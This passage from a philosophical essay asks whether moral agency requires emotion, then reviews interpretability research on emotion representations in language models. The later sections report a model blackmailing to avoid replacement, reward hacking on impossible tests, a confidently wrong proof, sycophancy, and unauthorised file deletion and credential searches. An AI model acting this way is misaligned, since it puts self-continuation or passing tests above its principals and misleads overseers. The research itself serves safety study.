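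Victoria McGeer (2008) raised a different objection, that a strong wish for order and consistency is itself a kind of passion. An autistic woman who is upset when someone breaks a fair rule is hardly acting from reason alone. Hume would say that another passion supports her morality.

Kennett's case against the need for empathy is stronger than her case against Hume. Someone can be thoroughly decent without readily sensing what others feel, if she is willing to ask and takes the answers seriously. But we have no clear example of a decent person who cares about nothing, and such a person is hard to imagine.

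### Would a robot be a psychopath?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applies the argument to machines in *Moral Appearances* (2010). He argues that if morality depends on emotions and robots have none, engineers can at most build robots that follow rules. He warns that such robots would be "psychopathic" and dangerous, and suggests that robots might instead learn to appear to have emotions.

Comparing a machine to a psychopath leaves out part of what is wrong with the psychopath. He lacks restraint, but he also wants money, excitement and status, and he gets angry when someone stands in his way. A machine may lack both the restraint and those drives.

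| Agent | What could lead it to harm people | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Person with psychopathy | Greed, boredom, anger, a wish for status | Fear of punishment, though often weakly |
| Machine that only follows rules | A bad rule, or a case that no rule covers | A better rule, or a person who steps in |
| Machine that pursues a goal | A goal that is easier to reach by harming someone | A goal that includes people's welfare, or limits on how to pursue it |

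A care-home robot might have a rule to give each resident her tablets at eight. One evening a resident has a rash and swollen lips, and the robot gives her the tablets she is allergic to. A psychopathic nurse might do the same, but he would see that she was ill and not care, or he might be stealing her proper tablets to sell. The robot has no motive to steal them. Its designers can make it safer by teaching it to recognise an allergic reaction, but teaching the nurse to do so would not make him care about her.

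So a machine that only follows rules is more like a literal-minded clerk than a psychopath. It can still do terrible things, as clerks have done under bad governments, because it will follow a cruel rule as readily as a kind one. Sympathy kept Huckleberry Finn from obeying a cruel rule, but the machine has neither sympathy nor anything to replace it.

But a machine with no drives would be useless for most purposes. As Hume's point implies, an agent with nothing to pursue has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Engineers therefore give their agents goals, which makes the comparison with psychopathy more apt. Suppose the care home rewards its robot for quiet nights. The robot might learn to sedate the residents. It would feel no greed or spite, but like the psychopath it would be treating people as means to its goal. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, recalls Nick Bostrom's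 thought experiment about a paperclip-making machine that devastates humanity without any malice, because it efficiently pursues the wrong objective its designers gave it. And if Hinton is right that intelligent agents will seek control, an agent built without greed or fear might still act in its own interest and compete with us.

A goal-seeking machine resembles a psychopath because its goals give no weight to other people's welfare. It could give weight to their welfare without having emotions, as the delivery robot does when it yields to a cyclist. We can't determine from the human evidence whether this would be enough, because no patient or prisoner has intact concern for others but no emotions at all.

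E.V.R. may be the better warning for designers, because he could say what a decent and sensible person would do and then did something else. Aharoni's participants were in prison, yet they could also pick out the acts that were morally wrong. A machine that answers ethical questions well has passed the same test as these men. To find out whether its answers guide its conduct, designers would have to give it a task that it can finish faster by breaking a promise, and see whether it keeps the promise.

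## Whether an emotion's role can be filled without feeling

Suppose a robot that feels nothing looks after an old man at home. One evening it lifts him out of the bath too fast, and he falls and breaks his wrist. The robot calls a doctor and stays with him. It works out that it misjudged his balance, tells his daughter so without blaming the wet floor, and gets its manufacturer to pay for his treatment. From then on it lifts him more slowly, and it asks about his wrist until the pain has gone. The robot has done everything that guilt, pity and fear might have led a good human carer to do.

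Nobody has built such a robot, and engineers' trouble with guilt variables, fixed weights and danger scores suggests that it would not be easy. If someone did build one, it would behave well, but it might still not be a moral agent, meaning something that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. Even if it were a moral agent, the daughter might find that blaming it made no sense. People often use an argument about behaviour, agency or blame to settle one of the others, so we should keep the three separate.

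### Moral zombies

Philosophers use "zombie" to mean an imaginary creature that is physically and behaviourally identical to a person but has no conscious experience. David Chalmers made zombies famous in the 1990s by arguing that if they are possible, consciousness must be more than the physical workings of the brain. Carissa Véliz (2021) applies the idea to ethics in *Moral zombies*. A moral zombie gives to charity, breaks promises and insults people as we do, but never feels pain, pleasure, guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to prison but feel nothing.

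She accepts that we can imagine moral zombies, but denies that they would be moral agents. They could do a lot of good or harm, but so can a hurricane. Her argument is about sentience, by which she means the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and it goes roughly like this:

1. An agent that has never felt pleasure or pain cannot understand what it means to help or hurt someone.
2. An agent that feels nothing cannot value anything.
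3. An agent that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
5. So an agent that feels nothing is not a moral agent.

The conclusion follows from steps 2 to 4 alone. Step 1 supports it separately, because an agent that doesn't understand what it is doing to people can't respond properly to moral reasons. A critic therefore has to answer both the claim about understanding and the claim about value.

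### Understanding pain without having felt it

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, since it has no idea what pain feels like. Véliz doesn't think we need to have felt every kind of pain to respond to someone else's. People who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what some other pains are like.

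Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that an agent can know a great deal about pain without having felt any. It can know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes the way people behave. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations. She also doubts that our own experience helps as much as we suppose. Someone who has felt only ordinary sadness would be presumptuous to think this tells her what depression is like. We also think it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what an octopus feels.

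The octopus example is less helpful than it looks. We can't imagine an octopus's pain in detail, but we may care about it only because we know our own pain is bad and suspect the octopus has something similar. If no human had ever felt pain, it's not obvious that anyone would think an octopus's recoil mattered. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious and lack only a particular experience, so her claim about an agent with no experience at all is partly speculative.

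People born unable to feel physical pain provide some evidence. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues showed twelve of them videos of people getting hurt. When the videos gave no sign of how the victims reacted, these patients rated the pain lower than other people did. But they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as anyone else. Having felt pain seems to help people recognise it when the victim isn't showing it, though people can partly make up for not having felt it. These patients do feel sadness and pleasure, so Véliz could say they have enough experience to understand the rest.

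We have supposed that the carer robot makes no mistakes, so its ignorance of what pain feels like does not lead it to miss the old man's pain. It lacks only the knowledge of what a broken wrist feels like. Semler compares this to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything new when she first sees red, but they generally assume that she already has the concept of red. Similarly, a doctor who has never had a migraine may understand migraines better than most of her patients do, though she doesn't know what one feels like. So step 1 is true of one kind of understanding, but Véliz has not shown that a moral agent needs that kind.

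She also doubts that unfeeling machines would behave well, because programmers can only give them stand-ins for moral reasons, such as a rule against making people cry. That rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmers can add an exception, but the machine will fail again in the next case they didn't foresee. Semler answers that this is a fault in programming by rules and has nothing to do with consciousness. That seems right, and engineers now train many systems on examples instead of writing out rules. But training brings back stand-ins, because a system rewarded for customer satisfaction may learn to flatter customers.

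### Valuing without feeling

Véliz argues that values can at most be items on a list for a machine that feels nothing, perhaps each with a number for its importance. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value". She takes this view from Hume and quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks that a person without feelings would find all options equally unimportant.

Damasio's patient who could not choose between two appointment dates seems to be an example of what Shoemaker has in mind. Unlike this patient, the robot can tell its options apart. It gives the old man's safety a much higher number than a tidy bathroom, and it acts accordingly. If it doesn't value his safety, this must be because the number doesn't matter to it.

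Semler argues that wanting something need not involve feeling. In her example, Thea wants a marker so she can write on a whiteboard. She feels nothing in particular about the marker, but her desire leads her to look for one. Many philosophers define desire by this kind of effect on behaviour, and by their definition an unfeeling robot could want the old man to be well. Semler adds that such a robot might care more about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own wishes.

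Véliz could answer that Thea would be annoyed if someone had taken all the markers. Thea just isn't feeling her desire at the moment, which is different from having a desire that nobody could ever feel. Hume's calm passions are similar, since the nurse who looks in on her patients without feeling any emotion would feel something if one of them died.

*Are current AIs moral agents?*, a student's examination essay, describes a Buddhist called Joe who takes a treatment that permanently removes his capacity for pleasure and pain. He keeps his principles and still reasons from them. Years later he wrongly concludes that killing the head of an important institution would benefit humanity, and he does it. Most people would blame Joe. If they are right, moral agents don't have to be sentient when they act.

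Joe once had feelings, so he doesn't count against step 1. Like E.V.R., whose brain was injured at 35, he may be using what he learned from emotions he no longer has. But step 2 is about what an agent can value now. Véliz would have to say either that Joe stopped valuing anything on the day of his treatment or that he still has some kind of feeling. The first is hard to believe, because he went on to kill for his principles. The essay makes the second easier for her to defend than it should, because it describes Joe as feeling bad for people in pain.

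The argument depends on what "value" means. If valuing the old man's safety means giving it weight in decisions, protecting it when nobody is checking, and giving up other things for it, then step 3 is plausible, because an agent that valued nothing in this sense could hardly act for moral reasons. But step 2 is false, because the robot does value his safety in this sense. If valuing his safety also requires being able to feel glad or upset about what happens to him, step 2 is true by definition. Step 3 then needs an argument, because the robot still seems to help him for the reason that he is hurt. Véliz needs a single meaning of "value" that makes both steps true. Her best attempt is to argue that an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Semler replies that this describes how people usually decide, but that they also make some moral decisions by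 working through the considerations without feeling pulled either way.

Véliz also wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it. This was true of the hiring and advertising software she discussed. People now often change what a language model does by explaining in plain English why it should do something else. This doesn't prove that the model acts for those reasons, but we can no longer distinguish machines from moral agents by saying that nobody can argue with them.

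### The case for moral agents that feel nothing

Semler's own argument is that nothing a moral agent must be able to do requires consciousness. In her account, the agent must act intentionally, which takes beliefs, desires and intentions, and it must have moral concepts. It must also respond to moral reasons. If a short cut would injure a bystander, for example, it must notice this, count it against the short cut, and be able to take another route. Finally, it must understand why some acts are wrong, by which she means that it can follow explanations, give them in its own words, and apply them to new cases.

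The old man's robot can do all of these things, so on Semler's view it is a moral agent. But she describes each ability by what it enables an agent to do, so her conclusion is not very surprising. Someone who thinks that real understanding includes a sense of how bad pain is will say that she left that sense out from the start. Semler knows this and challenges her opponents to explain why an agent that uses moral concepts correctly, gives its reasons and makes amends is still missing something essential. The challenge is fair, but someone could equally ask her for an example of an agent that does all this and is not conscious.

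She sometimes uses the zombie as her example, since a zombie would by definition use moral concepts exactly as we do. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) similarly concludes that moral reasoning, intention and reflection do not logically presuppose consciousness. But even if zombies are conceivable, which some philosophers deny, it may be impossible to build anything that reasons like a person without also making it conscious. As *Meta-ethics and AI* also allows, someone could accept all this and still hold that a complete moral agent must be conscious, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

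In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), Semler argues that existing AI systems lack mental states, so they cannot act intentionally, and have only a little of the moral competence that a moral agent needs. She also argues that handing moral decisions to them is wrong even if they get the answers right, because nobody is then acting morally. Language models have improved a good deal since she wrote the thesis, but better answers would not address this last objection.

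In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar (2026) argue that neither of the two abilities the political philosopher John Rawls called moral powers requires sentience. Rawls thought that someone with both abilities counts as a full and equal member of society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

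Acting from principles of justice is harder than merely acting in line with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls needed this distinction. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms only while it suits them, because a society of such people would fall apart when the balance of power shifted. The problem with these citizens is that they are unreliable, not that they lack warm feelings. So a machine is committed to justice in the way that matters if it would keep to fair terms even when it could gain by breaking them. Engineers could test this by simulating a vote many times, with the machine sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, although a clever machine might realise it was being tested.

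They treat affection the same way. Rawls thought a person's view of a good life includes attachments to others, and people usually feel these attachments. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a machine could have a functional substitute, a lasting tendency to weigh other people's welfare for those people's sake. They don't think any current system has either moral power, or that one will develop these powers unless engineers deliberately build them in.

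Reliability doesn't capture everything that philosophers have meant by acting from principle. Kant would have denied moral worth to the man who enjoyed helping others even if his enjoyment had been perfectly dependable. Rawls wanted a definition of a citizen that people with different religions and philosophies could share, so he deliberately left out disputed ideas about the mind. The fact that he did not mention feeling therefore proves little. Someone who finds artificial persons absurd can also reject his definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar concede that this response is defensible, and Lazar briefly defended it in earlier work.

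Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point out that if emotions are judgements, as the Stoics and Nussbaum thought, it may be possible to have an emotion without feeling it. Nussbaum remarks in passing that gods without bodies could care deeply about things in the world. The robot might then already have guilt and need no substitute for it. But the Stoics' distress also included a painful contraction of the soul, and it is hard to say what the equivalent would be in a machine.

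### Vulcans

An agent can lack emotion because it has no experience at all, like a philosophical zombie, or because it is conscious but has no feelings about what it experiences. Chalmers calls beings of the second kind Vulcans, after Spock's people in *Star Trek*. Spock's people have emotions and control them, but Chalmers's Vulcans never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. A Vulcan carer would hear the old man groan, see his face go white and think consciously about what to do, but would not be upset.

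The table shows who could be a moral agent on three views, supposing that they all reason and act equally well.

| A moral agent must have | Person | Vulcan | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | Yes | No | No |
| Consciousness of some kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only the right abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Véliz takes the first view and Semler the third. Many people who agree with Véliz about zombies may be less sure about Vulcans. If so, the robot bothers them because it isn't conscious, and giving it emotions would matter to them mainly as a way of making it conscious.

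Chalmers introduced Vulcans to ask whether we could wrong them, which is a separate question from whether they could do wrong. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) reports his view that killing a Vulcan seems wrong, even if the Vulcan has no desires. The philosopher Luke Roelofs partly agrees. In *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans* (2023), Roelofs argues that a conscious being matters morally if its experience presents it with reasons to act, even if that experience is neither pleasant nor painful. On this view, a being that saw and heard things but never experienced anything as a reason to act would not matter morally.

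Roelofs's distinction also helps clarify moral agency. A Vulcan that watched the old man fall and was not moved to do anything would be no more a moral agent than a camera. But a Vulcan that experienced his pain as a reason to help, and helped, would be hard to exclude just because it did not suffer with him. It would resemble Seneca's calm helper, though even the Stoic sage feels joy. Véliz might reply that experiencing something as a reason to act already involves some feeling. If so, such Vulcans are impossible, and the disagreement about them is mostly about how faint a feeling can be.

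A machine might be conscious but have no emotions, so finding out that it is conscious would not tell us whether it can feel remorse. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes that, to decide how to treat AI systems, we stop trying to establish whether they are conscious and instead ask about valence, meaning whether any experiences they had would be good or bad for them. It argues that we have a better chance of answering this question.

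### A body that can come to harm

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019) that a machine will not really care about anything unless it can be hurt. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and much else within narrow limits or they die. Damasio thinks that feelings are how a creature with a mind experiences the state of its body. When it is hungry, for example, it feels that something is wrong and is motivated to eat. A machine in a hard shell with a reliable power supply has nothing comparable at stake. Man and Damasio propose building robots from soft materials full of sensors, which could tear or overheat and would have to protect themselves. They expect such robots to have an equivalent of feelings, and so to have goals of their own.

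Somebody else chose the number that the carer robot gives to the old man's safety, whereas a robot that has to protect its own body would have its own reason to avoid damage. But that is only a reason to care about itself. Crocodiles are vulnerable too, and this doesn't seem to make them kind. Man and Damasio therefore suggest linking the robot's feelings to those of others, so that it feels good when they do. The robot's moral behaviour would then depend entirely on this link, which an engineer would still have to get right.

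Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, tried to say more about the link in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They warn that engineers have concentrated on teaching machines to recognise emotions and act out sympathy, and that a machine that can do this without sharing anyone's feelings is like a sociopath. They want a machine to learn what harm is through its own vulnerable body, and then use that knowledge to share the states of others. This is a proposal, not an experiment. It has the same weakness as the delivery robot that did not mind puddles, since a machine that understands harm through its own body may not notice harms that its body cannot suffer. A machine that dreads damage may also put itself first, and if it can feel, it might suffer.

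Véliz also suspects that sentience requires a body, perhaps a living one. She says that we feel as we do partly because our hearts beat faster when we are excited and we sweat when we are scared. Thagard makes a related objection to Hinton's motherly AI, arguing that a mother's care depends on body chemistry that a computer lacks. This fits his theory that an emotion combines an appraisal of the situation with the brain's detection of changes in the body.

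Thagard is right that chemistry matters in mammals. In 1979, Cort Pedersen and Arthur Prange injected the hormone oxytocin into the brains of virgin female rats already treated with oestrogen, and many of the rats began to look after pups. This shows how rats come to care for pups, but it doesn't show that care can arise only in this way. Aeroplanes, after all, fly without the flapping wings that birds rely on. Thagard would say that care is different from flight because the bodily state is part of what care is. If so, his objection is that Hinton's machine would not truly care about us, and Hinton could reply that he would settle for a machine that behaved as if it did.

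There is also some evidence that emotions can persist after losing much of the body's feedback. Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found in 1988 that people who had lost much of this feedback through spinal cord injuries still reported strong emotions. However, their faces, hormones and memories of a working body were intact, so they were far from disembodied.

### Is it enough to look sorry?

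Coeckelbergh, who warned that robots without emotions would be psychopathic, thinks the appearance of emotion may be enough. In *Moral Appearances*, he points out that we don't ask other people to prove they have feelings. When a friend's face falls and her voice shakes, we treat her as upset. He argues that if our moral dealings rest on such appearances, a robot that produced them well enough could take part too.

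A friend's tears are good evidence that she is upset, even though nobody can look directly into another mind, because she has a body and brain like ours and when we cry we are usually upset. They are weaker evidence if she is an actress on stage. A robot whose makers trained it to sound sorry resembles the actress, except that we can't assume it has real feelings when it is not performing. Its appearance of regret is weaker evidence of feeling the more deliberately its makers created it.

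Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point out that we know little of one another's motives. They cite Kant, who thought that we can never be certain even of our own, and conclude that we cannot demand a proof from machines that people could not give. They still want engineers to test a machine across many situations and to look inside it for the representations that guide its choices. The results would be much better evidence than a tremor in its voice that the old man's robot is committed to his safety.

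A sympathetic manner may still do some good. The old man may be less frightened in the bath if the robot sounds concerned, just as he might be with a nurse who sounded concerned while thinking about something else. But he may also trust the robot more than he should, or his daughter may decide that he has enough company and visit less.

### What blame looks for

P. F. Strawson gave the classic account of blame in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). If someone treads on my hand by accident, he wrote, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I will resent only the contempt. We resent the ill will or indifference that people show us, not simply the harm they do. We don't normally resent what small children or severely deranged people do. We take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards them, and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

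This explains why someone who has been wronged wants remorse as well as compensation. When a woman blames a friend for letting her down, she demands that he show her more regard. If he is sorry, he accepts the demand and minds having failed to meet it. Strawson thought that a person who asks for forgiveness admits to having shown an attitude that others could rightly resent, and renounces it. The friend can pay her compensation, or promise to set an alarm next time, without admitting to that attitude or renouncing it.

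The daughter in our story may be angry with the robot. It can admit its mistake, explain why the mistake was wrong, and change how it lifts her father. If blame is only a demand for these things, she can blame it and get everything she asks for. But if she also wants it to mind that he was hurt, she will be disappointed, however well it apologises. She may then decide that it was indifferent to him all along. More likely, she will decide that it never had any goodwill or ill will for her to respond to, and start to think of it as she would a faulty stairlift.

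Semler accepts that her argument will not persuade people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. She thinks that an unfeeling agent could still deserve praise for acting well, though praising it to make it happy would be pointless. In her thesis, Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents that we can hold responsible. An agent of the first kind could wrong the old man by rushing him, yet not be a suitable target for blame.

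Punishment is even harder to make sense of. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would only be for show, because loss of freedom only punishes someone who values freedom. People also lock up criminals to stop them from hurting anyone or to reform them, and an engineer could switch off or retrain a robot for the same reasons. But the examination essay notes that we also stop using a dull knife until someone sharpens it, without calling this punishment.

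Companies are a difficult case for the view that blame requires feeling. People blame an oil company for a spill, courts fine it, and the fine may make it more careful, although the company as such feels nothing. Semler mentions that many philosophers count companies as moral agents for reasons like this. But the people in a company can feel ashamed of what it did, and when the public demands an apology, it usually wants one of those people to deliver it.

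Véliz's main practical worry is that if we blame machines, the people who designed, sold and supervised them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine responsible, but it isn't evidence that the machine is not a moral agent. Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. If a manager orders a nurse to rush her patients and one of them falls, we can blame them both. In the old man's case, the daughter can ask the manufacturer whether anyone tested the robot with people who are unsteady on their feet. If nobody did, she can blame people who are able to feel sorry.

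## Emotion representations in language models and what changing them does

Engineers deliberately built the guilt variable, the empathic weight and the danger score. Researchers have found patterns inside language models that correspond to emotion concepts and affect the models' behaviour, though nobody built emotions into the models.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attribute this to how developers train these models (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast number of stories, conversations, news articles and forum posts. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character chooses differently from a calm one, so a model that represents how they feel will predict the text better. It can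 do this without feeling anything itself, just as a novelist can write about a jealous husband without being jealous.

In the second stage, developers train the model to write the part of a helpful assistant, which Anthropic calls Claude. They can tell it to be honest and harmless, but they cannot foresee every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. If a person would become desperate after failing at a task ten times, the model may write Claude as desperate after ten failures. The same reasoning applies to human states other than emotions. For example, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

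### Finding a direction for desperation

As a language model works through a text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to an emotion concept. Sofroniew and colleagues found the vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly like this:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
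2. For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences the emotion. The model was not to use the word itself or its synonyms.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and averaged its numbers for each emotion, starting far enough into each story for the emotion to be clear.
4. They subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
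5. They removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

Suppose the model used only two numbers instead of thousands. If they average (5, 1) in the desperate stories and (3, 2) in all the stories, the "desperate" vector is the difference, (2, −1). To measure how strongly a new passage matches the vector, we multiply each of the passage's numbers by the corresponding number in the vector and add the results. A passage at (4, 1) scores 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7, and one at (2, 3) scores 2 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = 1.

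Steering means adding some multiple of the vector while the model runs. Adding it once to (2, 3) gives (4, 2), which has a reading of 6. The model then continues from the altered numbers, although the text has not changed.

The vectors might have picked up only the vocabulary of emotional stories, so the researchers tested them on other texts. The reading on "guilty" was high, for example, when a user had gone to a party and forgotten his mother's birthday. In a harder test, a cheerful user writes that the painkiller Tylenol has stopped his pain and that he would like more. When the researchers raised the dose he had taken from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, the reading on "terrified" rose. Since the user was not terrified, the vector was responding to the danger he was in, much as an appraisal does, rather than simply tracking his mood.

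In other ways the vectors are unlike a person's emotions. The man who forgot his friend's appointment was upset for some time, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The readings instead follow the emotion relevant to the current passage. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own part at the end. The model can still keep track of a mood by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

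The vectors also affect the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed the description of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50 to about 77 per cent. The model did not have to carry out any of the activities it chose.

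### Blackmail and impossible tests

The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by having the model play Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic did not release this snapshot, and says the released version rarely uses blackmail.

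The reading on "desperate" first rose when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, so it then reflected the executive's desperation. It rose again as the model wrote Alex's reasoning, and jumped when Alex noted that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. When Alex went back to ordinary emails, the reading returned to normal.

This pattern could have been a coincidence, so the researchers steered the model.

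| Change | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | Blackmailed more often |
| More "calm" | Blackmailed less often |
| Less "calm" | Gave extreme replies, including one in capitals that the choice was blackmail or death |
| Less "nervous" | Blackmailed more often |
| Moderately more "angry" | Blackmailed more often |
| Much more "angry" | Told the whole company about the affair |

The last result fits Seneca's view of anger, because by exposing the affair the model lost the secret it could have used as a threat. Moderate anger did make the model more effective at blackmail, but this is not the kind of usefulness the Peripatetics claimed for it.

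Anthropic found a similar pattern in reward hacking. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that the test lists all shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" reading rose with each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut had passed. Across a set of such tasks, steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering it towards "calm" reduced it.

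When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters and glee when the tests passed. Increasing "desperate" raised cheating just as much, but some of the model's reasoning then looked composed and methodical, so someone reading it could easily have missed the problem. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional language might teach it to mask emotional states.

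The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* notes that activating the "happy", "loving" and "calm" representations also made this model sycophantic, so it agreed with users when it should not have.

### When calm makes a model careless

A more serious drawback appeared in a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, a safety report from April 2026, Anthropic describes experiments on destructive actions. The researchers started with records of real programming sessions in which the model had done lasting damage without permission, such as deleting files, overwriting another programmer's work, or altering a live database when the user had only asked it to diagnose a problem. They cut off each record just before the damage and let an early version of the model continue from there. The model was less likely to do damage if it first thought in writing.

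| Steering towards | Stopping to think | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical" | More | Fewer |

The researchers had not quite expected pleasant emotions to make the model more destructive. They suggest that unpleasant emotions make it dwell on a problem and feel less able to act, as they do in people. They found the same pattern without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, the model had higher readings on pleasant emotions, and lower readings on unpleasant emotions and careful traits, than in similar sessions where it stopped to think.

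Yet a later part of the same report links unpleasant emotions to bad behaviour. When Mythos Preview kept failing at a task, its readings on "desperate" and "frustrated" rose, sometimes just before reward hacking. In one session, the researchers asked it to prove an inequality that was unprovable as stated. "Desperate" climbed as the model tried and failed, then dropped when it settled for proving only a trivial case. It returned to this approach 56 times, and "desperate" rose briefly when it doubted that the approach would work. By the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" were rising while the model confidently presented an incorrect proof.

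These findings conflict less than they seem to, because hasty damage and deliberate cheating are different faults. A pharmacist who is too relaxed may skip the second check on a dose, while one who is desperate to keep her job may alter the log. Stopping to think helps with the first fault, but it may make the second worse by giving her time to work out how to cheat. The evidence about cheating is also weaker for Mythos Preview than for Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers watched Mythos Preview's readings rise during these failed tasks but did not report steering them.

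The system card also describes something that looks like guilt. In one training session, a fault left Mythos Preview without a tool for deleting files, so it planned to empty them instead. While it considered this, a feature the researchers label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model emptied the files anyway. The researchers found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many features without starting from a list of emotions.

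In another case, such a signal did seem to restrain the model. A user had asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the fix with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It looked for them in places it should not have searched, including the memory of a running program. When the researchers strongly increased a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more common and only a larger one stopped it. Anthropic's explanation is that a weak signal activates the idea of the forbidden action, while a strong one also triggers a "guilt/refusal circuit".

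"Guilt" may not be the right word for this. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the unsafe-code feature all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, but the top three are "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which are more like reactions to somebody else's wrongdoing. Even these have a similarity of only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The signal also has its effect before the act, whereas the Peripatetics said distress makes people repent afterwards. None of these cases shows the model making amends.

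### Results from open models

The Sonnet and Mythos Preview results come from the company that makes the models, and outsiders cannot examine the models' internals. Some researchers have therefore looked for emotion vectors in smaller models that anyone can download. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues at ETH Zurich repeated the extraction on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), using nine stories for each of the same number of emotions.

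In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main dimension along which the vectors varied had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. Van der Ben and colleagues found peak correlations of 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The correlation with arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was weaker and depended on which model had written the stories. It reached at most 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus, and 0.45 with stories by Gemma. So the stories researchers use may account for part of what they find in a model.

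The two models also differed in where they represented valence. In Apertus it emerged about halfway through the layers, while in Gemma it appeared early and then largely faded. Van der Ben and colleagues showed that the structure exists, but they did not steer either model, so they have not shown that it affects behaviour.

The case study *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* did test behaviour, using an older model, Gemma 3 12B, and the same kind of story about an assistant facing replacement. It steered the model along a single "desperate versus calm" direction made from 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation with opposite emotions.

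| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs that made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards calm | 0% | 73% |
| Towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Towards desperation | 80% | 80% |
| Strongly towards desperation | 0% | 7% |

The right-hand column matters because the blackmail rate can fall simply because the model's output has become incoherent. An earlier attempt to remove the model's "decision" to blackmail cut the rate to zero by reducing its output to nonsense. Steering just as strongly in four random directions also destroyed the output. Most runs steered strongly towards calm still made sense, so that steering did something more specific than disrupt the model.

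Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs. With 15, the rise from 67 to 80 per cent would be two extra cases of blackmail, which could easily be chance. The fall to 13 per cent would be a drop from ten cases to two, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the author did not compare it with the effect of a random direction of matching strength. The author is about 80 per cent confident that the steering effect is real, but only about 50 per cent confident that emotion explains it.

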